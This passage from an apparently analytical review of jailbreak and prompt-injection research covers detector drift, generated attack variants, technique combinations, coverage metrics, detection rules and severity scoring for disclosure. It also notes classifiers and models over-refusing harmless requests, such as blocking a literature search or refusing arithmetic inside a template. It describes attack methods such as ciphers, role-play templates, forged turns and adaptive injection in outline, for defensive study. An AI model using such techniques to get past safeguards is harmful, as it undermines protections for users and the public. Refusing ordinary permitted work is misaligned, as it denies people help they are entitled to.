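Jailbreaks generated by programs are better documented than those written by hand. *CRaFT* (2026), for example, uses an algorithm called AutoDAN, which starts with a set of prompts and repeatedly selects, recombines and alters them. The paper cites the original work on AutoDAN and reports using code from the HarmBench testing framework and starting prompts from the original AutoDAN dataset. Analysts hardly ever have this much information about the origin of a hand-written prompt.

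A citation does not prove descent, because researchers cite many methods only to compare their own with them. Researchers may also rewrite an algorithm from its published description, as Ul Haq and colleagues had to do with iLine because its code was not public. A comparison of the two programs' functions might then find nothing in common, even though one came from the other.

Lineage inference therefore works better for algorithms than for prompts. But an algorithm's lineage shows how researchers developed a method, and is little help in tracing where a particular prompt came from. That record omits attackers who write their own prompts.

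Algorithms such as AutoDAN could be more useful for testing lineage methods. A program that recombines prompts can log the parents of every prompt it makes. Researchers could hide the log, infer the lineage from the texts alone and check the result against it, much as Ul Haq and colleagues did with open-source software. Because many of the prompts would have two parents, this would test the kind of history that their method handled worst. But people rewrite prompts more freely than an algorithm that changes a few words at a time, so a method that passed might still fail on prompts like DAN.

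## Predicting new variants and testing the predictions

Defenders would like to use attack families to predict attacks that nobody has sent yet. The prediction might be another variant of a known family, a new combination of known techniques, or a mechanism that no earlier attack has used. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a detector that has learned the DAN prompts may well catch the next version of DAN but miss a request written in cipher.

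Each kind of prediction needs its own test. To test predictions of new variants, an analyst trains a detector on attacks from before a certain date and tests it on later ones. For new combinations, such as role-play with encoding, the training set can include attacks that use either technique alone, but every attack that uses both goes into the test set. For new mechanisms, the analyst withholds a whole family from training and tests the detector on it.

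Researchers often split their samples at random instead, which tests none of these. Suppose a collection has 40 copies of one template with different payloads, and a random 80% of the samples go into the training set. Each copy in the test set then has about 32 near-duplicates in the training set, so the detector only has to recognise the template.

Even well-designed tests usually measure whether a detector recognises a new attack when it arrives. Few studies have tried to predict attacks in the strict sense of describing them before they appear.

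### Drift in malware detection

Drift is change over time in the attacks a detector faces, which makes the detector less accurate. A test that mixes old and new samples hides drift, because the detector can be trained on malware newer than the samples it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (2018) describes this bias in Android malware research and gives rules for avoiding it. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), tests two detectors on 48 months of apps newer than their training data. Their ability to find malware fell at first and recovered modestly after month 28, so drift does not always make a detector steadily worse.

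In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured drift over a longer period, using over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (excluding 2015), about 37% of them malware. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one missed 1.7% of the malware from those two years, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 onwards. These are averages, and the miss rate varied widely from year to year. The false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same period, so the detector failed mainly by classifying new malware as harmless.

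New families account for part of the decline. The tagging tool AVClass2 sorted the malware into 1,380 families but found no family name for over 150,000 samples, roughly two-fifths of the total. A method that predicts each family's next variant can't be applied to samples without a known family. The speed of the decline also depends on the dataset. On an older one, the same type of detector missed 22% of malware in the first test year, 48% in the second and 45% over the next four.

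Detectors that examine behaviour may stay accurate for longer. *Moirae* (2026) reports that a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 61.5% accurate on apps from 2021. The Moirae system, which uses AI agents to examine what each app does when it runs and is not trained on old samples, stayed between about 87% and 92% accurate. It still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, because some programs did nothing harmful during the run. If its agents use recent language models, the models' training data may also include information about malware from the test years, which would make the comparison too favourable to Moirae.

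### Predicting a malware family's next variant

Howard, Pfeffer and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Signatures of Future Malware Variants*, tried to describe malware before it appeared and to use the descriptions as a vaccine. Their patent, *Cyber Vaccine and Predictive-Malware-Defense Methods and Systems* (Howard, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2020), explains the method. They clustered samples into families, put the members of each family in order and reduced each sample to a signature, in this case a list of 500 numbers that summarises its code, text strings and system calls. A neural network then learned to estimate a family's next signature from its last three and from *c*, a summary of the whole family:

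*s(n+1) ≈ f(s(n), s(n−1), s(n−2), c)*

Their detector classifies a file by finding the most similar files in its training set. They added the predicted signatures to that set and marked them as malicious. The detector would then classify a future file that resembled one of them as malware, even if the file was not close enough to any real sample.

Howard and colleagues trained the detector on malware from 2009 to 2011 and tested it on malware from 2012 and January 2013. Without any predictions, it caught 70% of the later samples but flagged 9% of harmless files. They suggest that some new samples came from changing the options in a malware kit, and that others kept enough old material to be recognisable. When they added 923 predicted signatures, one per family, the detector caught 11 more samples and raised no new false alarms. The median time between prediction and attack was nine days,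 and the longest was five months.

The 923 predicted signatures led to only eleven additional detections. Even if each detection came from a different signature, nearly 99% of the signatures added none. A simpler vaccine, made of slightly altered copies of each family's latest sample, might have worked as well. It would also widen the range of files that the detector treats as malicious, without requiring any knowledge of how the family had changed. However, Howard and colleagues had barely tuned the network, and they regard the result as a starting point.

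In earlier experiments they had predicted broader facts, such as whether a family would produce any more variants and how long it would last. These predictions were significantly better than chance even when based on a single sample from the family. Similarly, an analyst might be able to predict which new jailbreak templates will spread, even without being able to predict the wording of the next DAN prompt.

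### Drift in jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to measure drift in jailbreaks. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 are simulated, because JailbreakChat recorded each prompt's votes but not how often people used it.

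The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten prompts for each day from a pool of 76 exploits. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who choose popular prompts, and half imitated experienced users, who choose whatever is gaining votes fastest. If *vᵢ* is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for exploit *i*, the chances of drawing it are

*novice: P(i) ∝ vᵢ*

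*experienced user: P(i) ∝ dvᵢ/dt*

with negative values counted as zero. Each exploit that lacked a payload got a different harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

The misses of the detector trained only on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Piet and colleagues compared it with a detector retrained every week. Each week, they added the new prompts to the training set with the current detector's labels, treating every label as correct. Weekly retraining reduced the average share of missed jailbreaks over the test period from about 4% to 0.3%, while both detectors raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on human labels did no better. The false alarm rate has to be this low because harmless prompts are so common. Even at 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have 1,000 false alarms.

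Self-training worked only under favourable conditions. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, it could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with no retraining. Using only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain made it slightly worse than not retraining it at all. Retraining only the last step of the model, which takes less compute, also made it slightly worse.

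These failures occur because self-training retrains the detector on its own labels. If a new jailbreak resembles the old ones, the detector labels it correctly, and retraining on its details helps the detector catch the next variant. If the jailbreak looks entirely different, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining reinforces the error.

The simulated part of the dataset also makes the task easier than it sounds. Its 3,000 prompts are drawn from 76 exploits, so each exploit is used about 39 times. After an exploit first appears, most later examples repeat it with another payload, so the results partly measure how quickly old prompts return. A stricter test would score the detector only on the first week of each exploit. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also come from different sources, and a detector could learn to tell the sources apart.

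Piet and colleagues studied only single-turn, universal, handwritten jailbreaks, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The slow drift they found may therefore be specific to 2023. An attacker who knew about the self-training could also send a series of slightly unusual prompts until the detector learned to accept them.

### Generating variants from one example

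A defender can write variants of a known attack before attackers use them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that a company had seen one successful example of each of six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation and requests nested in another task. For each strategy, they asked a language model to summarise how the example worked and write similar attacks for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy and used the results to train a filter that checks prompts before they reach the protected model.

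The results are averages over three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The best method cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered versions. With ciphers, for example, the filter was trained on two codes and tested on a third. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the training set included harmless prompts from the same collection as the test.

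The generated variants contributed much of the benefit. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the single example, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. With the full set of variants, this fell to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a model write text patterns to block. After one example, these patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the trained filter did.

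This is the same idea as the malware vaccine, and the reported results were far better, but the tests were very different. Howard and colleagues had to predict what real malware authors would do over the following year, whereas Peng and colleagues produced both the original attacks and the altered versions themselves. The filter had also seen an example of every strategy in the test. Training it on five strategies and testing it on the sixth would have shown whether it could handle an unfamiliar family, and the benchmark already contains everything needed for that test.

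Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits cases where a single failure does little harm but may be inadequate if one answer could cause a disaster. They also expect that attackers who know how the system responds may find ways to exploit it.

### Predicting combinations

An analyst who withholds combinations can compare the results with a simple forecast. Suppose technique A works on 20% of requests, technique B works on 10%, and each works or fails independently of the other. An attack that uses both should then succeed

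*1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 28%*

of the time. If the actual rate is 60%, the techniques help each other, and if it is 5%, they interfere. Knowledge of the families would be useful if it predicted these departures from the simple forecast for pairs that nobody had tried.

FAR.AI, the safety research organisation, has tested combinations on a large scale. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, pooled 67 known techniques, which allow over 100 million combinations, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The results for the models available in July 2026 were:

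| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none.

The experts' results are the best evidence that people can predict which combinations will work. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations they chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The experts did not tailor their choices to particular models. But they concentrated on a small set of effective techniques, so many of the 385 successes are probably similar to each other and should not count as separate predictions. Their skill may mostly be knowing which individual techniques are strong, and the simple forecast would capture that too.

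Random and expert-chosen attacks exposed largely the same weak points. Across ten pairings of a model and an area of harm, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. A low-effort random sample could therefore predict where experts would succeed most often, even though it found far fewer successful attacks. Predictions from an earlier version of a model were less reliable. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers for the other four areas stayed about the same or rose.

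Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work, but that could still be nearly 300,000 of the 100 million. The experts' failure is more reassuring, since the same 500 attacks worked so well on the other models. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's answers, so we can infer little from the result about attackers who use them.

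*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack. This was inevitable, because the testers built their attacks from known techniques. The tests show that recombining old techniques, as the writer of DAN 10.0 may have done, still defeats some current models. Nobody can infer from these tests what share of future attacks will be recombinations.

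### Withholding a whole family

Piet and colleagues designed Active Monitoring to detect attacks unlike any in the training data. It examines a prompt only if the model's response sets off a filter for harmful content. It then tries the suspected exploit on ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and counts the prompt as a jailbreak if the responses contain at least five types. If the model just answered the original question each time, the ten responses would contain only one type.

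On the main dataset, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. This was worse than the self-trained detector, but it did not decline over the ten months. The researchers then tested both methods on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. About three-quarters of these prompts drew harmful responses, and the methods caught the following shares of them:

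| Attack | Prompts tested | Active Monitoring | Self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 79% | 14% |

The self-trained detector had missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks in the test by date, but that result did not show how well it would detect an unfamiliar family. The exact percentages are less certain than 2,800 prompts would suggest, because Piet and colleagues made all of them from 56 attack strings. Active Monitoring failed mostly when it could not separate the payload from a nonsensical string.

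Active Monitoring can recognise a jailbreak only after someone has sent it and received a harmful answer, but it helps defenders find out sooner. On the main dataset, it caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed, and analysts could add such finds to the detector's training set.

Training on one family may also affect how well a model resists another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. When they added attacks from a program that learns by trial and error to a training set of fixed attacks, the success rate of an unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of the added attacks followed the same two templates. Damianakis and Psounis cite this result in *AUTOPI* to argue that training attacks should cover many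 techniques.

The family that became more successful was an exception in this experiment. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an attack that adapts to the model fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The baseline also appears to be the model before any of this training, in which case the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two templates. If the researchers ran that family's attack on all 420 test cases, its successes rose from 108 to 129, which could easily be chance.

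Part of the overall improvement in resistance may also come from lost ability. After training, the model completed 49.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%, and a model that has become worse at following instructions will carry out fewer of an attacker's.

He and colleagues got much better transfer by training the model to check whether each action followed from the user's task. The success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell to 4.2%, and the model recovered some of its lost ability. This check does not require the model to recognise any family, but it would be hard to use against jailbreaks because the user who sets the task is the attacker.

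Some other evidence suggests that narrow training transfers poorly. Damianakis and Psounis cite the HarmBench study's finding that training against jailbreaks protects least against attacks unlike those in the training set. They also describe a case at Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in the output of software tools left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which used a model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, also did poorly on attack methods absent from their training data.

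The attacks in a withheld family also don't change during the test, whereas real attackers can adapt to a defence. He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections against several defences for Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the defences, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the fixed attacks were tried on all 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected as vulnerable. Even so, several defences that nearly stopped the fixed attacks did badly against the adaptive ones.

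### Predicting new mechanisms

GCG and AutoDAN were new to Piet and colleagues' detector, but researchers already knew about both. Tests of this kind can only withhold mechanisms that someone has already thought of, so they measure how well a defence handles attacks that are new to it, not whether anyone predicted them. The evidence for actual prediction is limited to a few malware variants, the generated variants in Rapid Response and the experts' choice of combinations.

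Theories about why safeguards fail can at least suggest where to look for new variants. For example, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's idea of mismatched generalisation implies that ciphers and little-used languages that nobody has tried yet may also work. This prediction is too broad to give a detector anything to search for.

Some taxonomies also contain testable predictions, such as the 106 leaves that Iyer and colleagues included without an observed attack. In a few years, an analyst could compare how many of the 106 have acquired real examples with how many new attacks fit nowhere in the taxonomy. The second count matters as much as the first, because a long enough list of possible threats will contain some correct guesses.

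## Using the families in testing, detection and reporting

Testers can use a taxonomy to find known attacks they have left out, even if it doesn't predict new ones. It can also help people write detection rules and sort the reports that researchers send to AI companies. But a label precise enough for planning a test may be too broad to show whether two reports describe the same flaw.

### Technique coverage

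Most jailbreak tests report an attack success rate, which depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Suppose a model complies with 1% of role-plays and 40% of enciphered requests. The success rate is 1% in a test with only role-plays, 4.9% with 900 role-plays and 100 enciphered requests, and 20.5% with equal numbers of each. The model is equally vulnerable in all three tests, and a real attacker would use the cipher.

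Technique coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories that a test has reached, makes such gaps visible. Testers can count every category from which they tried an attack, or only those in which at least one attack worked. The first count depends only on the test, but the second also depends on the model, so a low figure may mean either that the model is strong or that the attacker was unimaginative. Damianakis and Psounis count successes when they evaluate AUTOPI, their generator of prompt injections, and give separate figures for classes, techniques and sub-techniques.

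They use a formula to explain why omissions matter. Let *R(c)* be the share of scenarios in which a model holds out against the best attacker who uses only class *c*. If *C* is the full set of classes and *S* is the set that a test includes, then

*min R(c) for c in S ≥ min R(c) for c in C*

A test that leaves out the class of attack a model resists least overstates the model's robustness, however skilled the attacker is with the other classes. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios when an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to forging turns of the conversation. An attacker free to choose any technique should have done at least as well as the limited one, so the general search had evidently not explored forged turns thoroughly.

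Two tests can also rank in opposite orders on success rate and coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, another system for testing agents. ASPIRE succeeded more often when it only refined attacks that had already worked than when it only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). Of three defences tested with ASPIRE, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed more of the vulnerabilities (18.8% against 12.5%). None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

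AUTOPI had the widest coverage of the systems that Damianakis and Psounis compared. It succeeded with at least 31 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas (over 90%) against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. No other system succeeded with more than 22 (65%). CtH had the highest success rate for its cost, but it used the fewest techniques of any adaptive system in the equal-sized samples compared earlier.

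AUTOPI's lead was much smaller in those samples, which suggests that it led partly because it had more successes, and so more chances to reach each technique. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant model in the study, AUTOPI covered between 25% and 400% more classes than its rivals. With only six classes, this would mean five for AUTOPI, four for the best rival and one for the weakest.

These figures concern prompt injection, and the test favoured the attacker, who knew the user's task and could try many times. Each of AUTOPI's generated attacks also used a single sub-technique, so the results are little guide to how combinations perform. Coverage is also limited as a measure, because a technique that worked once counts as much as one that works every time. If testers publish the number of attempts and successes in each category, readers can calculate both coverage and the success rate.

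### The MLCommons results

Maple and colleagues applied the MLCommons taxonomy to eight open-weight models. They chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and gave them to every model both plainly and inside jailbreaks. They used twelve attacks but reported eleven, because their automated evaluator could not handle one that relied on deceptive framing. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference between the two safe-response rates the resilience gap:

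*88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points*

The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally in the overall average, the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests.

Maple and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because the larger models may have misinterpreted the altered requests or the evaluator may have misjudged the answers. A model may also refuse because it recognises the jailbreak's form, whatever the request. The version of GPT-3.5 that refused to add 1 and 1 inside a jailbreak template was an extreme case. Such a model does well on this benchmark but may refuse harmless prompts that look similar, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading the scores alongside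 a measure of capability.

Role-play jailbreaks, template jailbreaks and attacks that wrap a request in a set format had the highest average success rates. Unsafe responses increased most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Models had rarely given unsafe answers about such weapons when asked without a jailbreak.

The differences between attack categories are based on very few attacks. Twelve attacks can cover at most 71% of the taxonomy's 17 leaves, and at least four of its eight categories must have only one attack each. A category may have a poor result just because the organisers picked a weak example of it.

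The effect was larger in an earlier version of the benchmark, v0.5. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 35 of 39 text models received lower safety grades under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 points. The two versions tested different sets of models, and the organisers changed how they selected attacks, so the smaller fall in v1.0 does not show that models have improved.

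Tests that covered every family in this taxonomy would still leave out escalation over several turns. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Combining the two kinds produced a different ranking of the models and exposed different failures than either kind alone.

A low success rate can also be falsely reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Neither rate shows whether the successes came from one family, which a developer might block with a single fix, or from many.

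Failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists, either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but that nothing they tried worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced the leaderboard.

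### Detection rules for malware and prompts

Malware analysts often turn what they know about a family into a YARA rule. YARA is a free tool, created by Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal, that searches files for patterns. A rule has a name, a list of patterns and a condition. The patterns can be words, sequences of bytes or regular expressions, which describe text with variable parts. The condition states which combination counts as a match, for example any three of five patterns in a file smaller than one megabyte. Antonakakis and colleagues used a Mirai signature that is about as simple as such a rule can be. It matches a file that contains any of the text strings from the published code. Analysts commonly name a rule after the family, so a match flags a file and suggests a label for it.

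NOVA, an open-source tool by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, applies the same idea to prompts. A NOVA rule can contain three kinds of pattern:

- keywords and regular expressions, as in YARA
- example sentences, which match any prompt whose embedding is similar enough
- questions about the prompt for a language model to answer

The condition combines them, so a rule might require one keyword and a similar meaning, or accept a match of either kind.

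Of the earlier cookery templates, a keyword rule that looks for "as if writing a letter home to" would catch A and B but miss C, the paraphrase. A rule with the example sentence "answer as an old ship's cook writing to a friend" would probably catch all three, but it might also flag a novelist's request for help with a sailor's letters.

Keyword matching is fast and easy to check. Comparing embeddings requires a threshold, as it does in clustering. Asking a language model is slower and costs more, and an attacker can try to influence its answer.

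Both tools can miss disguised content. Analysts often run YARA on a program's memory because a packed file may contain none of the expected strings. A NOVA rule for a certain role-play will miss it in enciphered text unless something decodes the text first. Rule writers should also take their patterns from the exploit alone, or a rule could block a topic instead of a technique.

### Why most alarms can be false

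Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if jailbreaks are rare enough. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of 1,000,000 harmless prompts a day raises, as before, about 1,000 false alarms. If the service also receives 100 jailbreaks and the detector catches every one, the share of alarms that are real is

*100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%*

A reviewer would therefore read about ten harmless prompts for each jailbreak. Catching more jailbreaks can't help, because the detector already catches them all. Only a lower false positive rate can:

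| Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90.9% |

Writing a separate rule for each family can increase the number of false alarms. If a company wrote one rule for each of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, and each rule flagged a different 0.1% of harmless prompts, the rules would produce 34,000 false alarms a day and still at most 100 real ones.

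A rule's usefulness would also depend on how common its technique is. If 60 of the 100 jailbreaks used role-play and one used a rare cipher, rules that caught every case but raised 1,000 false alarms each would be right 5.7% of the time for role-play and 0.1% for the cipher. In practice, the role-play rule would probably raise far more false alarms, since many people ask chatbots for stories and few write in cipher. A company should measure each rule on its own traffic before deciding what a match should trigger.

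A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Piet and colleagues' Active Monitoring method, which tries a suspected exploit on other requests, flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Running it on the 1,100 alarms above would leave about ten false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. It would keep about 96 of the 100 jailbreaks, provided all of them had drawn harmful answers. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a harmless prompt that confuses one detector may well confuse another.

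How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what happens to a user whose prompt is flagged. Some companies block prompts automatically and deliberately err on the side of caution. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the uses that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers (models that screen for dangerous requests) are meant to stop, where the classifiers block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

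Researching jailbreaks can also trigger such a block. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security commentator describes asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks. The classifier blocked the request, and the service switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### When two reports describe one finding

A company with 200 jailbreak reports may have 200 separate problems or only five. In software security, reports of the same flaw normally share one identifier, which is possible because engineers can usually identify the faulty code. Jailbreaks have no faulty line of code, so a workable substitute is to treat two reports as one finding if a single fix stops both attacks.

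A family label narrows the search for duplicates. MLCommons assigns each attack to one leaf of its taxonomy, so an analyst first checks a new report against others in the same leaf. Two reports in the same leaf may still describe different attacks, because only 17 leaves cover all single-turn jailbreaks. To tell whether they match, the analyst has to remove the payloads, compare the wording and, if possible, retry the newer attack after fixing the older one.

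| What the reports share | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| The same template, with different payloads | One finding |
| The same template, on different companies' models | One finding, with a separate fix for each company |
| The same technique, with unrelated wording | Related reports, but one finding only if the same fix stops both |
| The same payload, with different techniques | Separate findings |

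Attacks that combine techniques are harder to match. Resilient Cyber mentions a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 that used look-alike characters and fictional narratives, among other tricks. If another researcher reported an attack that used only fiction, a system that allows one label per attack might file the two reports under different labels. Tagging each attack with all its techniques would reveal the overlap, but it wouldn't show whether the fiction made the first attack work.

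### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Companies also need to know which findings to deal with first. In June 2026, a disagreement over the seriousness of one jailbreak led Anthropic to take a major model offline. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, days after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

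Anthropic then found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. It called the case borderline and said it involved routine defensive work. By the end of the month it had announced Fable 5's return, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, confirmed that figure, which covers only the reported technique and not its whole family.

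The disagreement was mainly about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. There was no accepted way to measure that, and Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Scoring severity

The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
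- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no short-term fix, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

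Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a logging library used by many Java programs. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find it, the gain would have been large. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a severity level is hard to interpret without the date of the assessment.

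Discoverability can change even faster. A technique scores 0 on this axis while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public, so posting a jailbreak online can raise its severity overnight.

The capability axis also favours Anthropic's side of the dispute, because the Amazon jailbreak would score low if weaker models could do the same work. That score may be correct, but Anthropic is being graded under a framework it helped to write. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but warn that developers have an incentive to understate severity. Resilient Cyber would prefer the framework to be run by an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and Resilient Cyber's commentator is a founding member of that project.

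In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale uses capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's earlier draft. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard score from 0 to 10 for software vulnerabilities. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the list its executive director gave a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

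The bug-bounty programme 0DIN gives more weight to how widely a jailbreak works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* sets out the formula:

*score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)*

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak defeats, and *BM* is the share of tested models it defeats. *RT* is the share of subjects on which it works, and *FD* is the average quality of the prohibited output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak defeats seven of ten models, from three of five vendors, works on two of three subjects and has an output quality of 80%. It scores 6.95 out of 10. According to Thal (2026), 0DIN uses these scores to standardise how it sorts and discloses vulnerabilities.

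The 0DIN score and Anthropic's draft can rate the same jailbreak very differently. Suppose testers try a jailbreak on 15 models from six vendors, and it works only on the most capable one. Its 0DIN score would be at most 6.5, even with perfect output on every subject. Anthropic's draft might rate it critical if no other tool gave attackers the same help. A jailbreak that made every model repeat well-known facts about hacking could score 10 with 0DIN and zero on Anthropic's capability axis.

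Both systems account for the quality of the output, which a success rate does not measure. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested eight jailbreaks on models trained to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The more recent *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests that this drop is smaller in the strongest models. Researchers who use a jailbreak's success as a sign of danger should therefore measure the drop on the model in question.

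None of these scores identifies a jailbreak's family. The same role-play template might be harmless on a small model and critical on a stronger one. A cipher and a false claim of authority might get the same score for unrelated reasons. An analyst who treats "role-play" as a mild family and "encoding" as a dangerous one will misjudge many attacks. A record needs separate fields for family and severity, because family is more useful for finding related reports and choosing a fix, and severity for deciding how quickly to act.

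Severity also depends on where a model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters much more against an agent with access to a company's production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Software security has had the same problem with CVSS severity scores. A US federal directive recently stopped using them to set repair deadlines, partly because they do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system.

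### What to publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for shared records because a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on others. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only major developers they found with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether these agreements let a researcher warn a second company about the same attack. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks lets researchers do so.

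Elsewhere, researchers may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had explained how to make a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

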